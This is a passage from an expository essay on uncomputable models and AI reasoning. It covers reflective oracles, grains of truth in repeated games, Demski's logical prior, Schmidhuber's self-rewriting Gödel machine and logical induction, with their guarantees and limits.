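The rules also cover programs that may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never halts. The oracle then assigns output 1 some fixed probability between 0.3 and 0.5, and output 0 the rest. Each program therefore defines a proper measure, with probabilities that sum to 1.

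### A class that contains its own best predictor

A program can use a reflective oracle to find another program's probabilities to any desired precision. It first queries whether a probability is above one half, then whether it is above one quarter or three quarters, depending on the answer, and so on. Ten queries narrow the probability to within about a thousandth.

Kusum studied the class of all measures defined by programs with a given reflective oracle. One member of this class dominates all the others, and programs with the same oracle can calculate its next-symbol probabilities. Solomonoff's prior also dominates its class, but the programs that define that class cannot calculate its next-symbol probabilities.

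Putnam's construction does not defeat this best predictor. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the predictor gives the next 1 a probability greater than one half, and prints a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if it is no. This program belongs to the class, and if its weight is 1/1,024, the predictor's total log loss can exceed the program's by at most 10 bits. Whenever the predictor's probability is not exactly one half, the program's next bit is certain, and the predictor's log loss for that round is at least one bit more than the program's. This can therefore happen in at most ten rounds on average. In every other round the predictor gives exactly one half, and in the long run the program's bits become close to fair coin tosses.

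Kusum also showed that this predictor can learn from incomplete models. An incomplete model gives a lower and an upper limit for the probability of a 1 after each possible history. For example, it might put the probability between 0.6 and 0.8 after two 0s and allow anything from 0 to 1 otherwise. If the limits are computable and the data source's probabilities stay within them, the predictor's probabilities approach the permitted range with probability 1, even if the source is uncomputable.

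To prove this, Kusum constructed a rival that copies the predictor's probability whenever it is within the limits, and otherwise uses the nearest limit. Programs in the class can calculate the predictor's probabilities, so the rival belongs to the class too, and its total lead over the predictor is bounded. But the rival gains on average each time the predictor goes outside the limits, so the predictor can't keep going far outside them. If the limits and some fixed overhead take 1,000 bits to describe, the predictor's probability will be more than 0.1 outside the limits fewer than 35,000 times on average, over the whole infinite sequence.

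A model that predicts only the even bits is a special case in which the limits for every odd bit are 0 and 1. Kusum's result on random partial patterns follows from this, but the question remains open for Solomonoff's own predictor.

The best predictor is also calibrated on every sequence, including one that an adversary chooses. If it keeps giving probabilities between 0.69 and 0.71, the proportion of 1s on those occasions approaches that range, provided that predictions near its edges count for less.

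### Agents that face their equals

An agent can need a wider class of hypotheses even if physics is entirely computable. AIXI's hypotheses include every computable environment, but AIXI itself is uncomputable, so an environment that contains another AIXI can fall outside that class. Then the theorem that AIXI's predictions converge to the true probabilities doesn't apply.

Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game and choose the best strategy given their beliefs. If each player gives positive probability to what the others actually do, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. To apply this result, we need a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

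Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, describe a small class of strategies that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. Every strategy in the class cooperates until some chosen round or until another player defects, whichever comes first, and defects from then on. The best response to any belief about such opponents is also in the class. But a player who considers only these strategies could never learn to predict an opponent who alternates between cooperating and defecting.

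Larger classes lead to an endless regress. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match; otherwise the second wins. If each player tries to predict the other by running the other's program, both programs run forever. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that halting oracles would not help, because a program with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, other programs with the same oracle.

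With a reflective oracle, each player can ask which choice has the higher expected reward without running the other player's program. If the second player chose heads 60 percent of the time, the first would always choose heads. The second would then always choose tails, which contradicts the assumed 60 percent. The players' choices are consistent only if both choose heads exactly half the time. Heads and tails then have the same expected reward, and each player chooses between them using the oracle's random answers.

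Wyeth and colleagues extend this to a class that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to reasonable beliefs about the whole class. They prove that players who know the repeated game they are in eventually play approximately as they would in a Nash equilibrium. For unknown games, they use agents that regularly pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and act for a while as if it were true. These agents also approach a Nash equilibrium in any computable game, and their strategies can all be limit computable.

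In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) apply reflective oracles to agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. They argue that AI systems trained together need this, because each system changes as it learns about the others. An agent that predicts its own behaviour can use it as evidence about similar agents. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, such an agent can expect the copy to make the same choice and therefore cooperate, whereas an agent that treats the two choices as independent would defect.

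Real AI systems are programs, so a computable hypothesis can describe any group of them. But two systems of similar size can't each fully simulate the other in the time available, so they face a practical version of the same regress. The theory of reflective oracles shows that agents can have consistent beliefs about each other, but doesn't provide a fast way to find those beliefs.

### What reflective oracles do not provide

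A reflective oracle need not solve the halting problem. To test whether a program p halts, we could ask the oracle whether a second program, which runs p and then outputs 1, outputs 1 with probability greater than one half. If p halts, the oracle always answers yes. If p never halts, the oracle may also answer yes, so a yes doesn't show that p halts.

This class also has the same kind of limit as the others. No program with a reflective oracle can determine, for every program that uses the oracle, whether that program halts with probability 1. The usual proof still works, because a program could run the test on itself and do the opposite, and this question has no borderline case that allows a random answer. An agent limited to this class would give zero probability to a box that answered all such questions correctly.

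There are also many reflective oracles, and they can lead to different outcomes. If two drivers must each choose a side of the road, it is a Nash equilibrium for both to choose left, and another for both to choose right. Fallenstein and colleagues show that for every equilibrium of a game like this, some reflective oracle makes the players follow it. Wyeth and colleagues assume that all the agents share one oracle, a strong assumption if different people built the agents separately.

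Finally, no program can compute a reflective oracle's odds. If one could, the best predictor in the class would be computable and would learn every computable sequence, which Putnam's argument shows is impossible. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so a program could approximate one, but deciding when to stop it would pose the same dilemma as for a program that approximates the Solomonoff prior.

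## Can a computable agent reason about models it cannot run?

Nobody has the complete list L(2,000), but we can still prove things about it, such as that it is missing some string of 2,001 bits. *Why Turing Machines Aren't the Most General Type of Model* ends with Demski's suggestion that an AI could reason about its models in the same way, by representing them as statements in formal logic instead of as programs. It could then reason about any definable model, even one that no program can run.

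Running a model means calculating what it predicts. Proving something about a model means deriving a consequence from its definition by fixed rules, and a program can do this whether or not the model is computable. L(n) has a short definition. A string x is in L(n) if some program of at most n bits prints x and halts after a finite number of steps. A halting oracle is just as easy to define, since it answers yes to a program exactly when that program halts after a finite number of steps.

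### What a program can prove about L(n)

From the definition, a program that searches for proofs can establish that:

- L(n) has at most 2^(n+1) − 1 members, because there are only that many programs.
- L(n) is contained in L(n+1), because every program of at most n bits also has at most n + 1 bits.
- Any particular member of L(n) is a member, because a record of the run that printed it is a proof.
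- No program computes L(n) from n.

The first two facts hold for every n, so one short proof covers infinitely many lists.

The program cannot prove in general that its list is complete. By Chaitin's theorem, any consistent set of axioms can prove only finitely many of the lists complete. In *Busy Beaver Updates*, Aaronson describes the same difficulty for busy beaver numbers, since no systematic method can prove that every machine still running will never halt.

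An AI could also use logic to test whether the aliens' box is a halting oracle. It takes two programs, p and q, and writes a third that runs p and then q. The third program halts exactly when both p and q halt. So if the box is a halting oracle and answers yes for both p and q, it must also answer yes for the third program. The AI can make this prediction even if nobody knows whether p or q halts.

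AI systems already prove facts about uncomputable functions. In Fractran, a programming language that John Conway invented in 1987, a program is a list of fractions and its memory is one whole number. At each step, the program multiplies the number by the first fraction that gives a whole number, and it halts if none does. If the only fraction is 3/2, the number 8 becomes 12, 18 and then 27, and the program halts. BusyBeaverWiki's *Fractran* defines a busy beaver function for this language. Dos Santos and colleagues report that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 settled all the remaining cases for programs of size 21 by proving that hundreds of difficult programs never halt, which running them could not have shown.

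### Objects that settle down

In *The Importance of Uncomputable Models* (2009), Demski argued that people use uncomputable models in everyday life. The parts of a bubble, a planet or a grasshopper are always changing, but the whole returns to roughly the same state after a small disturbance. Demski called such states convergent and compared them to computations that can revise their answers.

Suppose a program displays a 0 or a 1 and can change the digit at any time. Even a program with a halting oracle cannot always tell whether the digit will eventually stop changing, and the same is true of the revisable outputs in Schmidhuber's widest prior. Demski concluded that if halting is uncomputable, convergence is "doubly so", and that we therefore use an uncomputable model of the world whenever we treat a bubble as a lasting object.

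Demski conceded that the argument has a weak point. In practice we care whether something settles quickly, and a program can find that out by simulating it for a limited time. Demski replied that the simulation may take more computation than reasoning about convergence in the abstract. Demski also acknowledged that the two kinds of convergence differ, since a bubble recovers from outside disturbances, which a computation doesn't face.

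The reply is a good argument for using proofs. If friction steadily takes energy from a marble rolling in a bowl, we can prove without tracing its path that it will come to rest at the bottom. But a program could find this proof too, and the marble's motion is computable. The argument therefore gives an AI a reason to have the concept of convergence, but not to expect uncomputable data.

### Does logic improve predictions?

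Yudkowsky's objection in the 2009 thread that Dai started applies to Demski's proposal, because proving theorems about an uncomputable system is itself a computation, which Solomonoff's prior already covers.

Demski largely accepted this, replying that if a system of deduction can express any computation, a prior that favours short statements in it is a Solomonoff prior. Demski thought the new prior could not strictly dominate Solomonoff's, because a program would have to approximate the new prior, but that it might have "additional desirable properties", such as explicitly recognising a halting oracle given enough evidence for one.

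An explicit belief could be useful even if it did not improve predictions. Solomonoff's predictor may come to expect the box's answers to be right, but that expectation is spread over many programs. In an AI that uses logic, the belief could be a single sentence that its designers could read and the AI could use to derive plans.

In September 2009, Demski, in *prior over assertions*, described a prior over logical statements and asked whether it was equivalent to Solomonoff's. Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), gave a precise version. It builds a random theory as follows:

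```
theory:   start with no sentences
          repeat forever:
              draw a random sentence, with short ones more likely
              keep it unless it contradicts the sentences kept so far
```

The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that the theory ever includes it. Suppose each draw produces the sentence A with probability 0.02 and its negation with probability 0.01, and no other sentence affects either. Whichever is drawn first excludes the other, so A has a prior of 2/3. Provable sentences have probability 1, refutable sentences have probability 0, and all others, including the claim that a certain box is a halting oracle, have probabilities in between.

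No program can carry out this procedure exactly, because no program can always tell whether a set of sentences is free of contradictions. Demski's approximation builds one random theory after another and searches each for contradictions for longer than the last. When it finds a contradiction, it removes the latest sentence and draws again. The proportion of theories that contain A approaches A's prior, but the size of the error at any stage is unknown.

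Demski also used this prior to predict sequences of bits, and conjectured that it does about as well as a prior over programs that may print the bits in any order, although either prior might need several times as much evidence as the other to reach the same conclusion. If the conjecture is true, expressing hypotheses in logic probably makes little difference to which patterns an agent can learn.

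The prior is also poor at learning from examples. Demski noted that seeing more and more cases of a general rule does not bring the rule's probability to 1. An agent that knows only that 90 percent of a long list of statements are true should also give each a probability of about 0.9, but Demski's prior does not guarantee this, according to Hahn's notes on a workshop about such priors.

### Can an AI understand its own design?

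Demski's 2007 post also claimed that an AI restricted to computable models could not comprehend the concepts behind its own construction. This is too strong, because having a concept is different from giving it a positive prior probability as the source of the data. Mathematicians can define L(n) and derive facts about it, so they have the concept, but they don't expect any data stream to contain L(n) for every n.

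A program that lists the theorems of set theory with their proofs eventually prints proofs that Solomonoff's prior M dominates every computable measure and that M is uncomputable. An AI limited to computable hypotheses could run this program. It could also learn to predict textbooks that contain these proofs, because a textbook is a finite string. The restriction limits the AI's hypotheses about where its data comes from, but does not prevent it from deriving facts about its own design.

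A narrower form of the criticism still holds. Solomonoff's theory does not specify how an agent would store or use such facts, because its hypotheses are whole programs. Demski remarks in the 2012 paper that individual beliefs are hard to isolate when the model is an algorithm. Such an agent might predict every line of a proof about itself without ever using the theorem to make a decision. But a designer could fix this by adding a store of logical sentences, without allowing uncomputable hypotheses.

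By Gödel's theorem, an AI that used formal logic could not prove that its own axioms were consistent, unless they were inconsistent. Demski anticipated this objection and answered that the same limit seems to apply to people.

### An agent that acts on proofs

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an agent that reasons about and rewrites its own program. The agent starts with an ordinary method for choosing actions and a second program that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the agent's hardware, its starting program, its designers' assumptions about the environment, and what it should maximise, such as expected total reward. A program can contain a copy of its own text, so the agent can describe its own program without circularity.

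The search looks for a new program together with a proof of this statement:

*Switching to the new program now has higher expected utility than continuing with the current one.*

When the agent finds such a proof, it switches to the new program. Continuing with the current program includes continuing to search for replacements, so the proof also shows that waiting for a better one isn't worthwhile. The new program may change anything, including the search.

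To find proofs, the agent tries short programs that generate them. In round i, it runs each program of probability P for 2^i × P steps, skipping those for which this is less than one step. A program with a probability of 1/1,024 first runs in round 10, for one step, and runs for 1,024 steps in round 20. Because every run has a step limit, a program that never halts can't keep the others from running.

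The agent can compare two utilities without calculating either. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of part of the proof search. If the change takes a negligible part of the agent's lifetime to make, it may be easy to prove it worthwhile, whatever the exact benefit. The same holds for the bet described earlier, whose odds and payoff are both busy beaver numbers.

Schmidhuber therefore sees no fundamental problem with an uncomputable environment. Physicists' theories are finite strings of symbols even when they describe uncomputable real numbers, and the agent's axioms can describe such an environment in the same way. If some strategy provably does best there, the agent can find the proof. If no proof exists, Schmidhuber argues that people have no fundamental advantage over the agent.

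People do, however, act on mathematical beliefs they cannot prove. In the 2009 thread, Dai noted that the Gödel machine already contained ideas much like his own, but he thought a machine should look for changes that are likely to be improvements, even if it can't prove they are. He also objected that its assumptions about the environment are fixed from the start, and nobody knows how to write down the assumption that the environment probably has a short mathematical description. The Berry argument is an obstacle to doing so.

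An agent also cannot overcome the limits of computation by rewriting itself. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) shows that if a program makes all the revisions, every problem the revised agent can solve is one that some ordinary program could already solve. A Gödel machine could prove more and more about L(n), but it could never turn itself into a machine that computes L(n) for every n.

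Lu also shows that an agent may have the right program without being able to confirm it. Suppose an agent has two candidate programs that always halt and output 0 or 1, and a teacher whose answers match one of them. No program can find, for every such pair, a finite set of test questions that is certain to reveal any difference between the candidates.

To see why, take any program p and let the first candidate always return 0. Let the second return 1 on input t if p halts at exactly step t, and 0 otherwise. If p halts, the candidates differ on only one input, so the test set must include that input. We could then find out whether p halts by comparing the candidates on the test set, which would solve the halting problem.

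### Probabilities for unproved statements

Ordinary probability theory does not tell an agent how to act on likely but unproved mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows logically from the axioms, so the laws of probability require the agent to be as sure of it as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit can't meet this requirement.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a computable method that assigns probabilities to such statements and improves them over time. The method treats a statement's probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of one half. Each day, the method sets new prices, while a slow, separate process proves theorems one after another.

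A trader is a share-trading strategy whose orders a program can compute in polynomial time. The method is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount of money.

For example, suppose exactly one of three statements must be true, but their prices are 50, 40 and 30 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 and later pay out exactly $1, for a profit of 20 cents. If such mispricing continued over an endless series of triples, the trader's profits would grow without limit. So the three prices must eventually add up to about $1, even while nobody knows which statement is true.

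Logical inductors also learn from frequencies, which Demski's prior did not reliably do. If no trader can find a pattern in certain far-off digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved three results about halting. Suppose an efficient method writes out an endless series of programs.

- If every program in the series halts, the probability that the nth one halts approaches 1 by day n, even if the programs take far longer than n days to run.
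- If the axioms prove of each program that it never halts, this probability approaches 0.
- If none of the programs ever halts but the axioms can't prove it, the probability that the nth one halts within f(n) steps still approaches 0, for any computable function f.

The third result applies to L(2,000). Once every program of up to 2,000 bits that will ever halt has done so, the inductor still can't prove that all the others run forever, and it never becomes certain that the list is complete. But for any computable time limit that grows with the days, it eventually gives almost no probability to another of these programs halting within that limit.

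A logical inductor can also assign a positive probability to the claim that the aliens' box answers every halting question correctly. If the axioms cannot refute a statement, its price does not approach zero in the long run. If it did, a trader could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on, spending no more than $1 in total. Each share might still pay $1, so the trader's possible profits would be unlimited. The claim about the box therefore keeps a positive probability as long as the axioms and the box's answers do not contradict it.

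This openness has a drawback. Even if a faulty box answered that the 215-state machine halts, a logical inductor based on ZF could still give some probability to the box being right about everything.

Statements about the inductor's own prices do not cause contradictions. Consider the statement "the price of this statement on day n is below 80 cents". Traders would buy if the price were clearly below 80 cents, since the statement would be true, and sell if it were clearly above, since the statement would be false. As n grows, the price approaches 80 cents so closely that no trader can tell whether it will be above or below.

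In 2009, Demski thought that no prior that programs can approximate could strictly dominate Solomonoff's prior, M. Logical induction and Schmidhuber's narrower prior both provide counterexamples. A logical inductor's prices approach probabilities that are at least a fixed fraction of M's on every string and exceed M's by arbitrarily large factors on some strings. This is possible because the prices, unlike estimates of M, can fall as well as rise.

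But no AI would ever have these final probabilities. On any given day it has only the prices it has calculated so far, and it calculates them by a computable procedure, so Putnam's construction can still defeat its predictions. Yudkowsky's objection therefore holds for any machine we could build.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses computing time inefficiently, it does not select which questions to work on, and most of its guarantees apply only in the long run. For example, if someone set every price to zero on the 23rd day, the algorithm would still count as a logical inductor, because its later prices would recover.

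Other researchers have tried to get similar results from a prior that an agent updates in the ordinary way. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* describes a modified version of Demski's prior that draws random programs, each printing a list of sentences, instead of drawing sentences one by one. Because a single program can print infinitely many axioms, the modified prior gives positive probability to theories such as Peano arithmetic, whose standard axioms form an infinite list. The post then looks for a similar change to the Eisenstat prior, a newer variant of Demski's.
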